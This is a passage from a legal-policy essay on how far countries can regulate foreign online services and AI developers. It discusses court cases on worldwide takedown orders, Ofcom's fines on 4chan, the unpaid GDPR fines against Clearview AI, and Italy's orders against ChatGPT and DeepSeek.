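The High Court of Australia had already answered a version of this argument in *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002). Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued the American publisher Dow Jones for defamation over an article in its magazine *Barron's*. Dow Jones had put the article online from servers in New Jersey and wanted the court to apply American law, which protects publishers more. About 1,700 of the website's 550,000 subscribers had paid with Australian cards. The court held that defamation ordinarily happens where people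 read the article and think less of the person. Gutnick could therefore sue in his home state of Victoria, under Victorian law, for the damage to his reputation there. He had promised not to sue anywhere else.

The judges thought publishers had little reason to fear every country's laws, because a publisher knows whom it is writing about and can usually work out where that person has a reputation. Dow Jones settled in 2004 and paid Gutnick damages and costs. The decision gave him no power over what readers in other countries could see.

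The Supreme Court of Canada went much further in *Google v Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its networking devices and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google had no part in the wrongdoing, but it agreed to remove 345 of Datalink's pages from the results on its Canadian search site. Datalink moved its offers to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. Seven of the nine judges upheld an order that Google remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, because an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. They said Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if it could show that obeying would break another country's law.

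Google instead went to a federal court in California, where Equustek did not defend the case. In November 2017 the judge barred Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States, relying on a statute that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. Google then cited this ruling in asking the British Columbia court to narrow the order. The court refused in 2018, because American law allowed Google to list Datalink's websites but did not require it to. Google could obey both countries' laws by leaving the websites out, just as the London reinsurers in *Hartford Fire* could have obeyed both British and American law.

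The European Court of Justice decided two cases on worldwide removal in the autumn of 2019. The first, *Google v CNIL*, concerned the right of people in the EU to have certain search results about them removed. Google removed such results from its European sites and offered to hide them from anyone searching in the complainant's country. CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted them removed from every version of the search engine and fined Google €100,000. The Court held that EU law required removal only on the versions for EU countries, together with measures that prevent people in the EU from finding the links through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them. The judges noted that many countries do not recognise this right, and that those that do may weigh privacy against the public's access to information differently. France's highest administrative court annulled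 the fine in 2020.

However, the European judges said that a national authority could still order worldwide removal under its own country's standards, after weighing the same interests. Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, they held that EU law on online hosts did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove insults against a politician for users everywhere. The order had to respect international law, but the Court did not explain what international law would forbid.

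### X and the stabbing video

In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in a Sydney church. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the country's online safety law, ordered the social network X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X hid them from users in Australia. The Commissioner argued that this was not enough, because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country. She obtained a temporary court order requiring X to hide the posts from everyone.

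In May, in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, Justice Kennett of the Federal Court refused to extend that order. The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the posts. He accepted that worldwide removal might be reasonable in the ordinary sense, but he did not think Parliament had meant to decide what people in other countries could see. On the Commissioner's reading, Australia would be regulating X's decisions in the United States and its dealings with users everywhere, which most countries would regard as a serious breach of comity. He also thought an American court would be very unlikely to enforce such an order. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

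The judge did not deny that the posts harmed Australians, or that some Australians would get around the block. He thought the statute allowed for some evasion, much as the French judge had accepted a filter that missed at least a tenth of users in France.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 has the same limit. The Act applies to foreign services with a significant number of British users, as a minister confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, *Social Media*, 2026). These services must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, and they must keep children away from pornography. But according to Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, they do not have to restrict what people in other countries can see (*4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026).

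Ofcom has tested its powers on 4chan, an American message board known for extreme content. 4chan told advertisers it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7 percent of its users were British, which would be about 1.4 million people. It has no staff, servers or assets outside the United States. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of illegal content and received no answer. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists penalties of £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information and £520,000 in March 2026, most of it for having no age checks. Ofcom also imposed daily penalties.

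4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their rights under the US Constitution. Judge Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits. The judge did not decide whether the demands violated the Constitution or whether American courts would enforce the fines (Curcio, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, 2026). He wrote that the forums had failed because they tried to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (quoted in Reason, *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court*, 2026).

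The judge nevertheless indicated that this protection would probably be strong. He noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. 4chan's lawyer quotes these remarks at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) and treats the dispute as won. The title overstates what happened, since Ofcom has not withdrawn any of the fines. But its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts blocked enforcement, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money.

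Other sites besides 4chan have not paid their fines. By the end of June 2026, Ofcom had imposed £6.1 million in penalties on nine companies that were based abroad or did not state where they were based, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report by the political blog Guido Fawkes that Dawes told the committee companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users instead, and three were still running unchanged.

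But unpaid fines are a poor measure of the Act's effect. The Act is meant to protect British children, and a site that blocks British users no longer exposes them to anything. Ofcom reports that nearly 80 percent of the hundred most popular pornography sites in the UK now check ages. Even Byrne, who has reason to emphasize resistance, writes that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Larger companies have more reason to comply because they could lose British customers, advertisers or offices.

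Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the few sites that refuse, or to order internet providers to block them. In late October 2026 Byrne still described a block on 4chan as a possibility, and said that his client was prepared for it. Ofcom wants stronger powers. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom cannot obtain such an order over an unpaid fine alone if the site has since blocked British users or otherwise complied. He also suggests letting Ofcom obtain orders against sites that have blocked British users but could easily readmit them.

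### Why most orders stop at the border

Courts and legislators in these disputes mostly agreed that a country may regulate what a foreign company shows to people inside it, and that the company must make a reasonable effort to keep banned content from them, even if some get around it. Worldwide orders are possible but rare. The Canadian order against Google is the clearest example, and it had two unusual features. A local order would have achieved almost nothing, because sales all over the world were harming Equustek. The Canadian judges also saw little reason to think that hiding the websites of a firm that had stolen trade secrets would offend other countries, most of which protect such secrets too. Neither reason applied to Australia's case against X, because Australia could have the video hidden at home and people elsewhere were entitled to watch it.

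This approach lets two countries with opposite laws each apply its own law on its own territory. Each country can also enforce its order, at least in part, by blocking the website at its border if the company refuses to comply. But the approach protects people only from what they see. The Nazi auctions and the stabbing video caused harm in France and Australia when people there looked at them. In the hospital example, the attacker was in C, so hiding the model from everyone in D would not have protected the hospital in D.

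### Which safety measures can vary by country

A developer of a hosted model can locate users more easily than Yahoo! could in 2000, because it can check payment details and phone numbers as well as internet addresses. It can also screen requests and answers with separate programs, called filters, and set them differently for each country. But developers do some of the most important safety work on the model itself, before anyone uses it.

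| Measure | Can the developer apply it in one country only? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing users; checking age or identity | Yes, for a hosted model | The developer controls each account |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, for a hosted model | They run separately from the weights |
| Labels and warnings to users | Yes | They appear on the user's screen |
| Publishing test results | Only formally | Readers everywhere can use them |
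| Extra training to make the model refuse requests | Partly | The developer could keep a separate version for each country, but would have to test and maintain each one |
| Choosing training data; pausing a training run | Usually no | One run produces the model that everyone uses |
| Protecting weights from theft | No | A thief needs only one copy, from any country |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | No | The results concern the same model everywhere |
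| Keeping weights unpublished | No | Downloaded copies cross borders |

The measures at the top of the table work well when the model harms its own user. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or sends sexual messages to children, country D can require filters and age checks for users in D, and these help even if they miss some users. For example, if a filter protects 90 percent of the children it is meant for, the other 10 percent remain at risk, but D has prevented most of the harm.

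A block that stops most users may still fail to prevent attacks on third parties. Suppose that twenty people in D each want to use the model to break into a hospital, and that a block has a 90 percent chance of stopping each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. At least one will therefore very likely get through, and one may be enough to shut down a hospital. The real figures could be worse, because people planning a crime will try harder to evade a block than people who want to watch a video.

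The reassurance publishers took from *Gutnick* does not help AI developers much either. Dow Jones knew it was writing about a man from Melbourne, so it could foresee that Australian law might apply. A developer that releases a model cannot know whom someone will use it to attack or where the victim will be, so it cannot identify in advance the few countries whose law matters.

D therefore has a strong interest in the measures at the bottom of the table, even though it cannot confine them to its own territory. It could order the developer to test the model or protect the weights, or it could refuse to let the developer sell access in D until it has done the tests. The second route is closer to what courts have accepted because the order concerns sales in D, although the testing benefits everyone. But a developer that leaves D, as four sites left Britain, no longer has to test anything for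 D. Withdrawal solves the regulator's problem when the service is a pornography site, but when it is a model that helps with attacks, most of the danger remains and the regulator loses its leverage.

Justice Kennett's objection to worldwide orders, that Australia would be deciding what people in other countries could see, is weaker for some of these measures than for others. Duties to protect weights from thieves and to test models take nothing away from lawful users abroad, unless testing delays the release. The objection applies fully to an order to stop training or to keep weights unpublished, which, like the refusal of the GE merger, overrides what other governments allow. For a worldwide filter, it depends on what the filter blocks. Blocking help with attacks on hospitals would offend few governments, since attacking a hospital is a crime nearly everywhere, but blocking political or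 religious speech would raise the same objection as the order against X.

The media groups' fear of a lowest common denominator also applies less clearly to AI models. When a company obeys the strictest speech law everywhere, people in freer countries lose access to material they had a right to read, whereas people in other countries usually gain when a developer protects its model weights to the strictest country's standard. Yahoo! changed its auctions for everyone after an order about France, and an AI developer may likewise find one careful procedure cheaper than several. This argument is less convincing if the strictest rule is badly designed, because its harmful effects would spread just as widely.

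Enforcement abroad would remain difficult. An American developer could argue that filters on a model's answers restrict speech, although in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat its output as speech. Duties to test a model or protect its weights look even less like censorship. But Judge Contreras's second point did not depend on free speech. American courts need not enforce a foreign government's penalties, whatever the company did, so a British or Australian fine for careless AI security could go unpaid like 4chan's. A damages award to the hospital in D would have a better chance of being enforced, because many US states enforce foreign judgments that compensate a private party, but not fines.

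## Clearview AI: data protection fines without a European office

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has no office, staff or customers in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Regulators there have still fined it more than €100 million because its database contains the faces of people who live in their countries. Clearview has paid none of the fines. The regulators relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which can cover a foreign company that sells nothing in Europe.

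### How the GDPR reaches foreign companies

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. Article 3 of the GDPR defines which companies it covers.

A company with an establishment in the EU, such as a branch or subsidiary, must follow the GDPR whenever it uses personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if its computers are elsewhere. In 2015 the European Court of Justice accepted that a single representative working permanently in a country can sometimes count as an establishment.

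A company with no establishment in the EU still comes under the GDPR if it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, whatever their nationality, or monitors their behaviour there. Prices in euros or pages in Polish suggest that a company wants European customers, but having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. An advertising network that follows people from site to site is a typical case of monitoring.

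A company that offers services in a country gives that country a claim to regulate it, as with the market country in the hospital example. Monitoring people in a country can also give it a claim, even if the company sells nothing there and does all its work abroad. The people it monitors are then the only link between the company and the country.

Under Article 27, a foreign company in either situation must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless it uses personal data only occasionally and with little risk. The representative keeps records and answers regulators' questions. However, under the joint guidance of Europe's data protection authorities, a regulator cannot make the representative pay for the company's own breaches. The duty therefore helps regulators deal with companies that intend to cooperate, but Clearview never appointed a representative.

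### The database and the fines

Clearview's programs copy photographs of faces from public web pages, along with the link, the page title and any name or profile text. Software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar faces have similar numbers. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the system compares its vector with the stored ones and returns up to 120 matching pictures with links to their sources. This account comes from *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a British appeal decision by the Upper Tribunal.

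In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, and three allied organisations complained about Clearview to regulators in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK. Clearview said it did not operate in the EU (Fortune, 2021). Because it had no main office in any EU country, no single regulator took the lead, and each could act separately.

| Date | Country | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Italy | €20 million fine; order to stop and delete |
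| May 2022 | United Kingdom | £7,552,800 fine (about €9 million); order to stop and delete |
| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million fine; order to stop and delete |
| October 2022 | France | €20 million fine; order to stop and delete within two months |
| April 2023 | France | €5.2 million penalty for ignoring the October order |
| May 2023 | Austria | No fine; order to delete the complainant's data and appoint a representative |
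| September 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million fine; up to €5.1 million more if the breaches continued |

The fines from the four EU countries add up to €95.7 million, or about €100 million with the further Dutch penalty. Clearview did not challenge any of these decisions, according to noyb. CyberInsider reports that, outside the UK, the company neither paid nor stopped using Europeans' data. Its database also kept growing, from over 20 billion images in October 2022 to more than 60 billion three years later, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

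### The British appeal

Clearview contested the British fine, issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Between June 2019 and March 2020, a few British organisations made 721 searches while trying the service. By the time the ICO acted in May 2022, Clearview's clients were in the United States and other countries, including Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

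In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction. It accepted that Clearview's clients monitored people's behaviour and that Clearview's work was closely related to that monitoring. But the GDPR does not cover activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal thought this exclusion protected Clearview because its clients did police and national security work for foreign states.

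Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. They held that the exclusion covers only powers that EU members kept for themselves, such as national security. Both sides had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for the club's rules to deal with the affairs of non-members.

They also held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, although its software collects and sorts the pictures without anyone looking at them. A hotel that records its lobby monitors its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. Similarly, the evidence included Clearview's pictures of one man with a child, performing music, carrying a handgun and in police mugshots, all ready for a search before any client had asked about him.

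Finally, the judges held that the GDPR would cover Clearview even if only its clients did the monitoring, because its processing was "related to" their monitoring. The lower tribunal had already warned that, on the opposite reading, a company could escape the law by collecting the data itself and leaving the monitoring to someone else.

### Clearview's comity argument

Clearview argued that comity should prevent Britain from regulating it. Everyone agreed that the ICO cannot regulate foreign police forces. Clearview's lawyer, Anya Proops, said that regulating their supplier would do so "by the back door", because it would change a tool they were using for their own state's work. She argued that the client's upload and Clearview's search were parts of the same activity.

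The judges answered that state immunity covers a private company only when it acts as a state's agent or exercises state authority. Clearview admitted that it did neither. It sold a commercial service, its clients could do their work without it, and it had been collecting and sorting pictures long before any client uploaded one.

Proops also relied on a presumption in British law that Parliament does not legislate for foreigners abroad, partly because doing so is usually "futile in practice". The judges replied that clear words override the presumption, and Article 3 expressly covers companies outside Europe. *Google v CNIL*, in which the European Court of Justice limited the removal of search results to Europe, did not help Clearview either, because the provisions on removal in that case had no wording like Article 3's.

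This is a convincing answer on immunity, but some of the comity problem remains. If Clearview had to delete the faces of everyone in Britain, police in Panama would lose part of a tool that their own government allows. The judges left the proportionality of the ICO's measures to a later hearing. The futility argument was weak evidence of what the legislators meant, though it fits what happened to the fines fairly well.

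Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not given judgment by early December. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone, that its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and that the GDPR covers services to foreign states. The charity Privacy International, which supports the ICO, argues in writing that the whole appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour (cited in Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Even then, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified.

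### Why nobody can collect the fines

A regulator can normally collect an unpaid fine by having a court seize money or property. Clearview has nothing in Europe to seize, and a country's jurisdiction to enforce stops at its border, so a European regulator would need an American court's help to collect.

American courts need not enforce foreign fines, as Judge Contreras noted in the 4chan case. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and the U.S. Supreme Court explained what counts as penal in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York law made company directors who signed false statements personally liable for the company's debts. A creditor won a judgment against a director under that law, but Maryland's courts refused to enforce it because they considered the law penal. The Supreme Court disagreed because the law's purpose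 was to compensate the creditor, not to punish an offence against the public. A GDPR fine is penal under this test because it punishes a breach of the law and is paid to the state.

British courts apply much the same rule to foreign fines. One reason for the rule is that a court collecting a foreign fine would be carrying out another government's policy, and would have to decide which governments' policies deserved its help. The rule lets Clearview ignore French privacy law from New York, but it also protects an American newspaper that a foreign government has fined for criticising it. Countries can make exceptions by treaty. EU members have agreed to collect many of one another's fines, but the EU has no such agreement with the United States covering data protection.

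The GDPR also lets individuals claim compensation, and under *Huntington* American courts have more freedom to enforce those judgments than to enforce fines. But an American court would first ask whether the European court had jurisdiction over Clearview by American standards, and Clearview could argue that it does no business in Europe. Each person's damages would probably also be small.

Clearview might also be unable to pay the fines. In March 2025 a federal court in Chicago approved a settlement with Americans whose faces were in the database. The settlement gave them a 23 percent stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, because Clearview did not have enough cash.

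### Pressure on customers and managers

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers, who are within their jurisdiction. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the police authority 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used the service unlawfully. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview was illegal. These measures can keep the service out of Europe, but they do not stop customers elsewhere from searching Europeans' faces.

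The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, the regulator reasons that directors are liable if they know about the breaches and could stop them but let them continue.

In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria. The complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and is not a charge. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria punishes some deliberate misuse of personal data with up to a year in prison. A criminal case could name individual managers and use procedures that work across the EU. The main risk to those managers, as to Lieutenant Demons, would be arrest on arrival abroad. A manager who stays at home is fairly safe, because extradition usually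 requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and copying public photographs is not ordinarily a crime in the United States. Prosecutors would also have to prove what a particular manager knew and intended, which is harder than fining a company.

### Slow payment is a different problem

Unlike Clearview, many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but Ireland has still collected very little of the fines its regulator has imposed. By September 2026 the regulator had levied about €4.5 billion and companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). This is because an Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and appeals can take years.

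Google, Meta and TikTok have offices, bank accounts and customers in Europe, so Ireland can collect whatever fines survive the appeals. In August 2026 TikTok lost an appeal against a £12.7 million British fine over children's data, more than three years after the ICO imposed it (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). Such delays benefit these companies and weaken the deterrent. But even a final judgment would not let regulators collect from Clearview.

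### Models trained on everyone's data

Developers of large AI models also copy much of the public web, including names, photographs and personal stories from people in nearly every country. If a developer sells a chatbot in Europe, the GDPR covers that service and very probably the use of Europeans' data to train the model behind it. People do not have to be customers for the GDPR to cover the use of their data. The Court of Appeal took that approach in an earlier case about a news website, and the Upper Tribunal cited it.

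A developer with no European customers or office would be harder for regulators to reach. The judges accepted that merely gathering data about behaviour is probably not monitoring. Clearview went further by sorting its pictures by face, so that a client could find what the web showed about one person. A developer training a language model usually wants a system that can write or code, which does not require arranging the training data by person. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm note, treats the case as important for AI companies that train on personal data, but on this reasoning training alone would bring few of them under the ruling.

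If customers used a model to identify strangers or compile profiles of them, a regulator could argue that the developer's processing is related to its customers' monitoring. The link would still be weaker than in Clearview's case, because Clearview collected its data only for that purpose, while a general-purpose model has many uses. The comity ruling would apply more easily, so a developer could not avoid the GDPR just because some of its customers are foreign armies or police forces.

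Personal data is much harder to delete from a trained model than from Clearview's database. Clearview stores each picture separately and can remove it, but a trained model has no separate record for each person. A developer can block answers about someone, but removing all influence of that person's data from the weights may require retraining the model.

Limiting a deletion order to one country is hard for both Clearview and AI developers. After a 2022 settlement in Illinois, Clearview used location data, server addresses and words such as "Chicago" in web addresses to identify pictures linked to the state, and stopped creating face vectors from them. But it estimated that only 2 percent of its images carried location data. An order covering everyone in Britain would face the same difficulty, and Clearview says a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with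 UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). An AI developer told to exclude one country's residents from its training data would also have to guess who they were.

Data protection law would help little with the hospital attack. If the developer had trained its model on patients' records from countries D and E, both could object, and E's claim would not depend on sales. But that claim would cover only the use of the data, and a model trained without any patient records could be just as good at breaking into a hospital's network.

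Most frontier developers also have more to lose in Europe than Clearview, which had only a few trial users there. A small developer that publishes its weights for free and earns nothing abroad is much more like Clearview.

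## ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy: shutting a service out of one country

Clearview could ignore European regulators partly because it had no European customers to lose. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has customers, and a regulator can threaten its access to them without collecting any money. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has done this twice. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to stop using the personal data of people in Italy, and in January 2025 it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek a similar order. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, changed the service and restored it four weeks later. DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian app stores but denied that European law applied to it and left its website open to Italians.

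### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante learned of it from the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot processes its users' data with every message, so in practice OpenAI had to block users in Italy.

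The Garante could not have shut down ChatGPT in the United States, but it did not need to, because OpenAI cooperated. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The block dealt with only part of the problem, because OpenAI had also trained its models on web pages about Italians and kept running those models in other countries.

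OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the board offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met the first seven of the nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

| Condition | People it had to cover | Due in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A notice explaining how OpenAI trains on personal data | Everyone whose data it used, including non-users | 30 April |
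| 2. A tool for objecting to training on data from third parties | At least people connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 3. A tool for correcting false output about oneself, or deleting the data if correction is impossible | At least people connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 4. A link to the notice at sign-up and at the first login after the ban | Users connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 5. Consent or "legitimate interest", not contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | Users | 30 April |
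| 6. A tool for objecting to training on one's own conversations | At least users connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 7. An age gate that relies on the age users state | Users connecting from Italy | 30 April |
| 8. A plan for real age checks, to start by 30 September | Children under 13, and older minors without parental consent | 31 May |
| 9. An information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites | The Italian public | 15 May |

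ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). Several conditions allowed OpenAI to treat Italians differently from everyone else, but it opened its form for opting out of training to all European users, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes. The same privacy law applied across the EU, and regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states were opening their own inquiries, so an arrangement for Italy alone might have lasted only until another regulator issued an order.

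The last two conditions were due after ChatGPT returned to Italy. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried out the ninth condition, a media campaign, but OpenAI disputed this finding. The Garante had the most power over OpenAI while ChatGPT was unavailable. To regain that power, it would have had to impose a second ban, and it chose a fine instead.

### The fine and the move to Ireland

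In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million, in a decision dated 2 November. It found that the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about the training, had no way to check users' ages and had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante. It also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month media campaign.

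OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, so that the Garante could collect if it won. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge held that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case, so she did not examine the alleged breaches.

She based this on a part of the GDPR called the one-stop shop. When a company has an establishment in the EU and uses data in ways that affect people in several member states, the regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead. The other regulators can comment on and object to the lead regulator's draft decisions, but they normally cannot fine the company themselves. Clearview had no EU establishment and therefore no lead regulator.

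OpenAI gained a lead regulator while the Italian case was under way. It had founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment.

The Garante accepted that Ireland now had the lead, but only for continuing breaches. It sent the Irish regulator its files on those and kept the breaches it considered finished. The judge found no legal basis for this division. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's data protection regulators coordinate. Under the opinion, if a company sets up its main EU establishment during a case, the case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision has been made. The Garante pointed out that the opinion described this situation as arising "mainly" with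 continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that on the Garante's approach nobody could know which regulator was competent until someone had decided whether each breach was over, a question that is part of the merits.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the breaches. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects the Irish regulator to take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case no regulator could. Under the Board's opinion, the case continues before the new lead regulator, which supports the first view. But the opinion is not binding, and the Irish regulator would have to act on it before a court could settle the point.

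The record so far gives the critics some support. By March 2026 no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Several had passed their files to Ireland. The Garante could still appeal at that point.

The ruling gives companies a reason to time the opening of an EU office. About a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. *Establish, Then Escape?* describes a scenario in which DeepSeek opens one a month before the first fine. Under the Rome court's reasoning, every pending case would have to move to the country DeepSeek had chosen.

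But an office also exposes a company, because it gives regulators assets to seize and lets the lead regulator win changes for the whole EU at once. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause, for nearly a year, its plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. It also took X to court in Dublin, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok.

The other countries keep a few powers over a company that has a lead regulator. They can handle cases that affect only their own residents, and in an emergency they can impose measures on their own territory for up to three months. Italy could therefore still shut out ChatGPT temporarily, but it would need the Irish regulator or the Board for anything lasting. Italy has its full powers over companies with no EU establishment. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American operator of the chatbot service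 Character.AI, €158,000, partly because the company had been late to appoint an EU representative, according to Radiocor's *AI*.

### DeepSeek's answer

Italians could use DeepSeek's chatbot on the web from November 2023, but it drew little attention until the company launched an app worldwide on 15 January 2025. Millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and why. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

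On 30 January the Garante found that the app was no longer available, but the website still worked and Italians who already had accounts could log in. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) immediately barred DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The reasons listed were that DeepSeek offered its privacy policy only in English, stored the data in China, had no EU representative, did not state a legal basis for each use of data and had not properly answered the Garante's questions.

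DeepSeek's argument had some basis. A company does not fall under the GDPR merely because Europeans can open its website, and DeepSeek had no office outside China and ran no advertising in Italy. The Garante addressed the point in one sentence, treating it as beyond doubt that DeepSeek offered its service to Italians. The best evidence for this is the app, which DeepSeek had placed in the Italian app stores and could remove.

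The order effectively excluded DeepSeek's app from the Italian market, but not its website. In December 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM (2025), described the website as accessible from Italy, and its officials had recorded the chatbot's answers to questions in Italian a few days earlier. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market, which is true only of the app.

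The AGCM opened its own case because it thought DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek did not respond when the AGCM first tried to deliver its notice in April 2025, so the AGCM published it in its bulletin in June. By September DeepSeek had hired Italian lawyers and was offering remedies. These included permanent warnings in Italian, stronger ones on medical, legal and financial answers, a full Italian translation of its terms of use, and training its models to hallucinate less. The AGCM made these promises binding and closed the case without finding a breach. If DeepSeek breaks its promises, it faces a fine of up to €10 million, though collecting it in China would be as hard as collecting from Clearview in New York.

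DeepSeek shows its terms in Italian to users whose internet address is in Italy, according to its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the document setting out its promises. It can therefore recognise most Italian users and could have blocked them, as OpenAI did. The AGCM noted that the translation would be the site's first national version, which fits poorly with DeepSeek's claim that it was not in the Italian market.

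Authorities within a single country can make competing claims to regulate a model. The AGCM required better warnings on DeepSeek, a service the Garante had ordered to stop handling Italians' data. The AGCM's decision does not mention that order. The communications regulator, AGCom, argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces in Italy, but the AGCM disagreed.

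DeepSeek probably cooperated with the AGCM because that agency asked for less than the Garante did. Adding warnings takes little work, while satisfying the Garante could have meant changing where DeepSeek stores its data and accepting a law that it said did not apply.

### Blocks in other countries

DeepSeek cooperated more readily in South Korea. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads of the app on the privacy regulator's recommendation, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and appointed a local representative. The app returned in late April with a revised privacy policy. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw the app or comply with the rules on sending data to China. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies have offices and large revenues in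 Europe, which gives a German regulator more power over them than over DeepSeek.

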